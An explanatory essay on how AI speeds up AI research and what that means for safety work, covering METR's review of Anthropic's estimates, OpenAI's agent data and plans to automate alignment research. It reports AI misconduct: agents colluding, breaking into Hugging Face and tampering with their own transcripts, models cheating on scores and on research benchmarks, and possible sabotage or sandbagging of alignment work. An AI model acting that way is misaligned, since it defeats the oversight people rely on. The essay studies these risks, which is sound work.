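Infobae reports that the evaluators treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

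METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers worked on tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. They were using the AI systems of early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much faster AI makes them.

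It is also hard to know what people mean by "12 times". *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines an earlier claim of a fourfold uplift. Taken literally, in Cotra's sense, that claim covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. The writer thinks it very unlikely that AI was helping even that much.

Someone clicking on an emoji is probably making a simpler comparison, such as with how long her last few tasks would have taken by hand. That comparison overstates the gain, because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher who asks an agent for 20 charts might have drawn three herself, and the other 17 are worth much less to her than the time it would have taken to draw them. Amy Deng studied 5,305 records of METR staff working with a coding agent. Her study in METR's *Notes* offers such records as a way to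 find an upper bound on productivity gains, not the gain itself, perhaps for this reason.

Measures of code output have a similar flaw. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

If staff exaggerate by about the same factor in each poll, a doubling between two polls suggests that the newer model helps a good deal more than the older one, even though neither figure is right.

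### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial avoids these problems by measuring how long people take instead of asking them. METR tried to repeat its 2025 trial with newer tools, and reported in a February 2026 progress update that AI now probably speeds developers up. But the trial no longer worked well, because developers had come to rely on AI and did not want to risk having to work without it.

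METR's update on the trial quotes a developer who realised he was leaving out tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour and makes no difference to the others, so all ten take 55 hours instead of 100, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If he enters only the five tasks that AI can't help with, the trial will measure no speed-up.

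A trial like this therefore tends to understate AI's effect, while polls tend to overstate it. Even a perfect trial would measure only how long developers spend on tasks they had already chosen to do. It would miss the experiments that the Anthropic researcher said people used to skip, and would not measure how much a quicker experiment improves the next model.

### What the redactions take away

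Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could then say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. The evaluators submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

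The published benchmark analysis, which is the weakest part of the case, is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one. The evaluators settled near two because of stronger evidence, but readers cannot check it because most of it is missing from the report. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who believes that AI is dramatically accelerating research, also wants far more concrete evidence.

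Mowshowitz thinks the redactions mean the evaluators have a stronger case than they could publish. They may, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. People who disagree now would probably still disagree, though by less, if they could read all 100 pages.

The public has to trust the evaluators, so their independence matters. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Mother Jones adds that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that companies decide whether to give it access.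 It is hard to tell which way any bias would run. A company about to sell shares to the public may want to appear to be moving fast, but one whose chief executive has just asked the industry to slow down may not.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his post, in which he says that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". His agreement is some evidence because he has seen the data, but it isn't independent confirmation.

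### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic was more cautious in public a few months earlier. According to Benzinga (2026), it wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluators calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". An Associated Press story carried by KSL quotes their conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that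 was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In the autumn Anthropic published estimates of the speedup in its system cards, the documents about the testing and risks of each new model. Mowshowitz gives them as at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because the evaluators included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. System cards will tend to understate the speedup inside Anthropic whenever its best models are unreleased.

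Anthropic has also published results on fixed tests. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. These figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has audited them. They measure performance on set tasks, and training code is only one of the things that determine how fast models improve.

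McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks".

### What OpenAI has measured

On 18 November OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which covers how well its agents do the tasks its researchers actually give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

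These tasks are closer to everyday research than a benchmark is, but they change from month to month. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the models stayed the same. The success rate would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder tasks.

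The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Chan and colleagues had found little data on how well AI systems monitor large training runs, and the 79% figure is some of the first. But the agents were much weaker at several of the engineering jobs that a large laboratory depends on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

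Most of the important ideas still come from people. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some people working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one credited it with key insights, and another said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

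Use of agents has grown much faster than their success rates. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 worth of agent time a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day. That month, agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. But spending and hours measure what goes into research, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful counts as much as one that finds a better training method in the same time.

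OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team willing to lose 40% of its people in effect values 60 people with agents as highly as 100 without them, an uplift of about 1.7, far below Anthropic's twelvefold figure. However, in another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, so many of them may value it at more than one extra colleague each. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and they show how much an estimate of uplift can depend on the wording of the question.

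OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Mother Jones calls this a small increase in the rate of progress. The 1.2 is the OpenAI figure most comparable to METR's 1.9, and it is much lower.

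The companies may be moving at different speeds, but the comparisons also differ. The evaluators at Anthropic compared the company with its own past, which may have been slow, whereas OpenAI's figure is compared with an estimate for the leading models of all developers. OpenAI's period also starts in August 2025, long before its researchers used agents heavily, so a recent acceleration would have little effect on the average. However, OpenAI's two figures roughly agree. If labour and experiment compute count equally, as Cotra assumed, an uplift of 1.7 makes the search for better methods 1.3 times as fast. If methods supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises by a factor of about 1.15, which is close to the 1.2 from the index. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the uplift comes from a hypothetical question and the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

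## How faster progress can leave less time for safety work

If AI progress speeds up, safety researchers will get less done before dangerous capabilities arrive unless their work speeds up by the same factor. The simplest reason to doubt that it will is that some safety work takes the same number of months however many AI agents help.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which appeared in September 2026, describes an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up progress so much that years of it happen in months or less. The paper's 22 authors, who include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worry that society would then have less time to avoid dangers, for example by agreeing not to develop a capability, and less time to adapt to those it could not avoid. They also fear that people would lose oversight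 of the research.

### Work that AI labour cannot hurry

Calendar-bound work is safety work that developers cannot shorten by adding AI labour. The September paper's example is vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of vaccine. Passing a law and watching how a model behaves over six months of ordinary use are also calendar-bound.

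Some dangers also take time to develop. The paper acknowledges that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time. These delays therefore favour attackers only where defenders face more of them. In computer security, both sides work mostly with software and could keep pace with each other, though organisations may still be slow to install a fix that an AI system wrote in minutes. Attackers may already be gaining an advantage. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though a single month's reports may partly reflect greater attention to the problem.

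Even a little safety work that can't be sped up can matter a lot when AI progress accelerates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous level of capability is 24 months away at the old pace and safety work would take all 24. Nine of those months go to a trial that nobody can shorten, and 15 go to research and engineering that AI can speed up. If AI progress then doubles in pace, the dangerous level is only 12 months away. The trial still takes nine months, so AI has to make the other work five times as fast to fit it into the remaining three.

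Doubling the speed of the safety programme's research and engineering would not be enough to finish in time. That part would take 7.5 months, but the whole programme would take 16.5, and AI would reach the dangerous level 4.5 months before the safety work was done.

The speed-up that safety work needs rises steeply with the pace of AI progress:

| Pace of AI progress, compared with the old pace | Months until the dangerous level | Months left after the nine-month trial | Speed-up needed in the remaining work |
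|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 16 | 7 | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 12 | 3 | 5 times |
| 2.5 times | 9.6 | 0.6 | 25 times |
| 3 times | 8 | none | impossible |

In this example, METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, covers everything from a modest demand on safety researchers to an impossible one.

The result also depends heavily on the length of the trial. If the trial took three months instead of nine, the other 21 months of work would have to go only 2.3 times as fast to keep up with a doubled pace. Nobody has measured what share of real safety work is calendar-bound. The example also treats all safety work as essential, whereas a developer that ran out of time might be able to drop the least important parts.

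Progress may accelerate to more than double the old pace. The September paper uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the return to research, to project what would happen once AI did all the research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. Under those estimates, each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then software would be improving ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, which is shorter than most safety trials.

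This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, and it starts from full automation, which no company has reached. The estimates of r, which cover three areas of AI research, are also uncertain. In two of those areas, the plausible range extends below one, where progress would slow down.

### Steps that depend on one another

In the 24-month example, the trial and the other work happen one after the other. If they could run at the same time, the 12 months left at double pace would be enough for the trial, and the other work would only have to shrink from 15 months to 12. Starting calendar-bound work early therefore helps a lot.

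Some safety experiments can't start until earlier steps are finished. Suppose researchers want to stop a model from hiding its mistakes. They first need a model that does this, then a way to detect when it does, then a change to the training method. After retraining the model, they have to find out whether it stopped hiding mistakes or just got better at hiding them. A thousand agents can try different detectors at once, but none of them can test the retrained model until training ends.

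Capabilities research has the same problem. The September paper points out that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it up, and that a large training run can take three months or more. But developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, and more efficient methods shorten the run needed to reach a given level of capability, so safety researchers can't count on a gap of that length between models. It is unclear how far either approach can go. Where they work, the model that evaluators tested may have been changed or replaced two months later.

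### Fixes that have to work on the next model

Researchers can only test a safety method on existing models, but a developer also needs it to work on the model it builds next. AISI warned in its 30 November 2026 primer on AI R&D automation that the speed-up from automation could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every six months, and evaluators need four months to find out whether a safeguard holds. That leaves two months to apply the findings before the next model is ready. If the developer starts finishing a model every three months and evaluations still take four, the results for each model arrive a month after the next one is ready.

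Having less time for safety work matters more if safeguards do not reliably carry over from one model to the next, and there are signs that some do not. Christiano said in his lectures in November 2026 that AI models increasingly cheat to get high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In an interview summarised in Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that better grading of models' work should help for the next few generations. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If the next few generations arrive twice as fast, researchers will have half as long to find a better approach.

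According to Inc. Russia (2026), AISI told the prime minister in a letter that researchers have no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would keep more powerful systems under control. Such evidence is hard to get before those systems exist, so its absence does not show that the safeguards will fail.

### More work to check

Faster research produces more code, experiments and models, and somebody has to check them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run a single national project to build AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. She recommends requiring more oversight the more AI speeds up the research.

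Some of that growth would happen automatically under the rules she describes. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled, Anthropic's whenever it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. If effective compute quadruples every year, OpenAI's rule requires evaluations every six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the rule requires them every three months, and the evaluation team has twice as much to do.

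At OpenAI, agents now do nearly 48 hours of work a day for each researcher, up from about four at the start of 2026, according to AISI's letter. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a researcher would spend almost five hours a day checking. If it takes a fifth as long, checking would take more than nine hours and leave no time for anything else.

Automatic tests can do some of the checking, but they don't show whether an experiment was a good idea or whether its result means what the agent claims. The letter warns that companies whose agents produce more work than people can check will have to use other AI systems to check it, and that mistakes these systems miss could affect later generations of models. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become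 "extremely hard" for people to follow. He thinks AI reviewers will then be necessary, but AI systems can obscure what they are doing.

The September paper adds that people who stop doing the research themselves will gradually lose the expertise they need to notice problems. It also cites an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a hacking test, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Reviewers use such transcripts to see what agents have done, so more review time would not help much if agents altered them.

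### Governments and other institutions

Laws, new agencies and physical defences can take years to put in place. The September paper concludes that governments have to start preparing before the dangerous capabilities exist, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

Governments take months to act even when they move quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that an AISI official met Australian leaders in 2025 and that Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. International agreements usually take longer. ITPro reports that Prime Minister Burnham wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and that Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

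A year of negotiation is riskier when AI improves faster. AISI once found that the length of hacking tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. During a year of talks, that length grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and by a factor of more than five if it doubles every five. Extra compute and AI-assisted research could both have contributed to the faster rate, but the delay is equally risky either way.

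Governments also tend to learn about new capabilities late. Inc. Russia reports AISI's concern that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. If a government learns about a capability three months after its developer does, it loses an eighth of a 24-month window but a quarter of a 12-month one.

Some institutions could move faster with AI's help. The September paper recommends using AI in policymaking and writing emergency plans in advance. It cites an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which AI helped people find common ground in political deliberation. Better tools might speed up the drafting of a treaty, but governments would still have to trust each other enough to sign it.

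### Whether faster progress now means slower progress later

In 2023 Christiano argued that rapid progress would be partly offset by slower progress later. AI systems at the time had an "overhang", meaning they could do more than anyone had got out of them, because few people had tried to turn them into useful agents. If cautious researchers leave an overhang alone, capabilities jump when investors notice it and money and people rush in. Closing it early brings the gains while AI is still fairly weak, and leaves less to gain suddenly when AI is strong.

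He roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced might bring the most powerful systems forward by only half a year, because investment, chip production and the training of new researchers would not speed up by as much. The world would lose a year early on and get half a year back near the end. If a month near the end is worth twice as much to safety as a month now, the loss and the gain balance. He expected late months to be worth a good deal more, because people invest more in safety as a danger gets closer, and because he thought most existing safety work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to the danger.

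Even with this allowance, he thought that faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful overall, though less harmful than it looked. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* uses similar reasoning to argue that publishing what AI agents can and cannot do significantly reduces risk, even though it may attract more investment.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says this technique took a few years to become widely known, after which developers trained their models to use it and the models improved significantly. The reply also claims that small early gains can bring catastrophe much closer. That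 claim is weak because, if AI improves at a steady exponential rate, a one-off gain worth a month of progress brings every later milestone forward by a month, or by less if other inputs such as chips don't speed up too.

Christiano's argument works less well for research skills than for most others. It relies on slower inputs to hold back later progress, but a research skill speeds up one of the main inputs, the discovery of better methods. It also continues to speed up that discovery, whereas a technique like chain-of-thought prompting gives a single gain. The supply of chips and power would still limit progress, so some of the effect he described would remain.

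His reasoning could even support automating research early. If AI systems learned to do research in the 2030s, they would probably have far more chips to run on than they would now, so the jump would be larger. But the September paper estimates that a single leading developer already has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach that level at today's running costs. If so, the compute overhang is already very large, and waiting a few years would affect the size of the jump more than whether it happens.

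Christiano now wants developers to slow down. In the interview with Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He argued that developers should pause work on better methods until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a developer that saw its models going wrong might be unable to stop, because a rival could steal them and carry on. This is consistent with his 2023 view that time is most valuable near the danger, since he now thinks the danger is near.

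People who expect AI to advance more slowly have less reason to pause now. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. The quotation at the head of the episode is "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This is a version of Christiano's old argument, except that public understanding, rather than safety research, improves as AI gets stronger. If Erdil is right, a pause in 2026 might use up political support that would be more useful several years later.

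### Whether stronger models teach safety researchers more

Some opponents of slowing down argue that safety researchers need strong models to study. When people called for a pause in 2023, one reply was that researchers would have to test their ideas on systems no more powerful than GPT-4, which developers could already control fairly well. Christiano thought it fairly likely that he would look back and say good safety work only began once there were systems in which people could study the risks.

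Later events support the argument that safety researchers need capable models to study. Nobody could have learned how 1,200 agents conspire by studying a model that could barely use a web browser. But this is a weaker argument against slowing down in late 2026 than it was in 2023, because researchers would now have plenty to study during a pause, including models that cheat, break into other companies' systems and try to cover their tracks.

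The argument also concerns how strong the models are, but acceleration does harm by leaving less time to study each one. Suppose four generations of models separate today's systems from the dangerous level. At the old pace they take 24 months to arrive, so researchers get six months to study each one. Doubling the pace cuts that to three months. Safety researchers would learn most if developers reached a strong but still controllable model and then stayed there for a while. That requires developers to be able to stop, which is why Christiano puts so much weight on security.

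Learning from stronger models also has a limit, because researchers can learn from a model's misbehavior only if they can still switch it off. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that trial and error may not work for systems more powerful than people, since losing control of them would be irreversible and probably catastrophic.

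## Using the same skills to automate alignment research

Alignment teams can use the same agents as capabilities teams. Supporters of automated alignment research doubt that people will work out unaided how to align superintelligence, so they want to build AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research and have it do most of the remaining work. If they succeed, the skills that bring dangerous systems closer will also help make those systems safe.

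### Leike's proposal and the Superalignment team

In 2022, Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed building a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, meaning an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The name comes from the business term for the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike reasoned that people can solve only a tiny share of all problems, and that aligning superintelligence might not be a problem they can solve. An alignment MVP would be a more modest target. It would not need to be smarter than the best experts, because machines work faster than people and can try many ideas at once. It could also be imperfectly aligned, since a system can help with research without having access to the open internet or revealing everything it knows.

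The proposal relies on good ideas being easier to recognise than to produce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leike said this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. A researcher could then ask a model for 100 alignment proposals, or a million, and keep the best one. A company with too few alignment researchers could use compute to make progress on alignment. Leike responded to doubts that anyone could judge a machine's proposals by arguing that people who can't tell whether an alignment proposal is good will have the same trouble with proposals from other people.

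He saw that a system like this might speed up AI progress more than alignment, since the two kinds of research are so similar. But he thought developers would automate AI research at about the same time anyway, so an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. This is a good defence of the alignment teams that build such agents, but not of the skill itself, because it assumes that capabilities teams will be using it too.

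OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would lead a new team with a promised fifth of the compute the company had secured by then. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of compute. To train this researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help people grade work they could not easily grade alone. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

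In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike distinguished designing and running experiments from deciding what to work on. He expected AI progress to automate the experiments whatever his team did. To speed up alignment relative to capabilities, the team would have to automate the decisions, such as choosing a research direction or working out what to do after finishing a paper. By this reasoning, alignment researchers would have got the coding agents of 2026 without any effort of their own, and the agents that would speed up alignment more than capabilities are ones that can make those decisions.

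### From one generation to the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by four critics of the plan at AISI (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), clearly describes how it would work. A developer would build a series of agents, each more capable than the last.

1. People check that the first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align its successor, Agent 1.
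3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the research on Agent 2.

Checking Agent 0 on its own may not be enough, because Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

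The plan works best if each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so that the old one can align the new one. But smaller gaps mean more steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the later ones. Suppose each assessment has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, and nobody notices afterwards. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10%. At 5% per assessment, it is about 40%.

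People delegate more of the research as the agents improve. Early on, agents build tests, monitor other models and improve models against measures that people chose, while people set the direction and weigh the evidence. Later, the agents propose new lines of research, invent the measures and write much of the safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to a funding body judging the results of a grant.

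Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes the best case for this route. If people could work out by themselves how to align a superintelligence, they could also build an alignment MVP, an AI that does alignment research at the level of a top human expert, because aligning that AI should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. The MVP could then do the rest of the work faster. This route would therefore work whenever humans could solve the problem alone, and it may work even when they couldn't. Carlsmith points out that people already make the equivalent assumption about capabilities research, where nobody expects human researchers to build superintelligence by hand.

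Carlsmith's argument shows that automating alignment research is at least as feasible as the alternative, but the agents also have to be available in time. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as a top expert, so there should be a period, though perhaps a short one, when agents can do this research but can't yet escape. He thinks doing a huge amount of alignment research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous, and he wants developers to hold back capabilities even if the automation succeeds.

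Carlsmith adds that the plan needs enough data, compute and staff. Agents that sabotaged the research or held back their best work could make the plan fail at any step, so developers would have to prevent this or check the work well enough to catch it. Carlsmith focuses mostly on how people can tell whether the research is any good, which is a problem even with honest agents.

### How people can check each kind of research

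Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it:

| Kind of research | How people check it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | See whether a score has improved | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions, check the mathematics | Working out which parts of a model produce a behaviour |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging whether a strategy for aligning superintelligence would work |

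Carlsmith calls research conceptual when nobody can test it before they have to rely on it. Einstein's theory of relativity required a great deal of abstract thought, but it made predictions that physicists could test, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual. He is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because scientists have a good record of agreeing on which results hold up. People have a much worse record in philosophy and political debate, where disagreements can last for centuries.

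People can check research by examining the work or by examining whoever produced it. AI can help examine the work, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by arguing both sides. Carlsmith doubts that this help is always enough. He thinks a large team of untrained workers would struggle to judge a new string theory paper, even if they could break it into small pieces and listen to AI systems debate it. People who can't judge the work can still look at how its author does on tasks they can judge, and ask whether that performance is likely to carry over to the research.

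Uncertainty about what an AI system is trying to do weakens Leike's claim that proposals from machines and from people are equally hard to judge. A researcher reading a colleague's proposal usually has good reason to think the colleague is trying to get the right answer. She may have no such evidence about an AI system, which might have learned to produce whatever its graders like. Without that evidence, she would have to examine the proposal itself more thoroughly.

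Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first. Agents that are good at experiments could try out thousands of ways of checking AI work, study how skills carry over from one task to another, and improve methods for seeing what goes on inside a model. People could then use the best of these methods to check agents that do conceptual research. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP doesn't require a major untestable breakthrough. But he concedes that deciding whether one is safe is partly a conceptual task, because somebody has to combine many pieces of evidence into a single judgement of the risk.

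### What automated researchers have achieved

By late 2026, researchers had tried several times to carry out the testable part of the plan to automate alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

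Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the most thorough trial, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), on an Anthropic fellowship programme. They picked ten ways models misbehave, such as deceiving people, flattering them, revealing private information, and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). For each, they chose three to five benchmarks and a small open model that did badly on them.

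Four agents surveyed the research on a failure, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to a monitor, another copy of the same model. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents shared their findings on a forum and a leaderboard. They were not allowed to train on test questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

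They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap. They combined the benchmarks so that a method had to improve results on every one to score above zero.

The agents found an effective method for each of the ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better on nearly every comparison in Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI to simulate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. However, when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to new tests, so the success depended partly on people choosing a varied set of benchmarks.

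The safety gains also came with a larger loss of capability than the headline result implies. All ten of the best methods made the small models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged.

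For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

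Chen and colleagues and Anthropic both decline to call this a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing how they scored, so they had no chance to improve them. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best one, and luck probably inflated its score. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

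I think another result is more informative. The agents did about equally well in 30 new runs that started from one of the human ideas and in 30 others where they chose their own starting point. Leike had expected choosing what to try to be the difficult part, but on these tasks, having experienced people choose did not noticeably help the agents. The choice may have been easy here because the agents had read the published research and mostly refined known methods. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique.

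Another test, the closest to the plan's step from one agent to the next, had a weaker model try to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%. This is encouraging, but the two-point gap between the models is only about seven weeks of progress at Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year. The early version had also received some alignment training, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive the further training that developers normally give a model.

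A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the attempts because they tend to show up in these models' written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

### A loop that stops

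Chen and colleagues gave their agents one model to fix. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a project led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeats the process on each improved model. In every round, automated attackers try to get harmful answers out of the latest model. An AI agent then uses the successful attacks to test training recipes, first in small trials and then at full scale. The developers adopt the new version only if it resists attacks better without becoming much worse at following instructions or much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

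They tried this on four open models, then tested the models with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and was not used in training.

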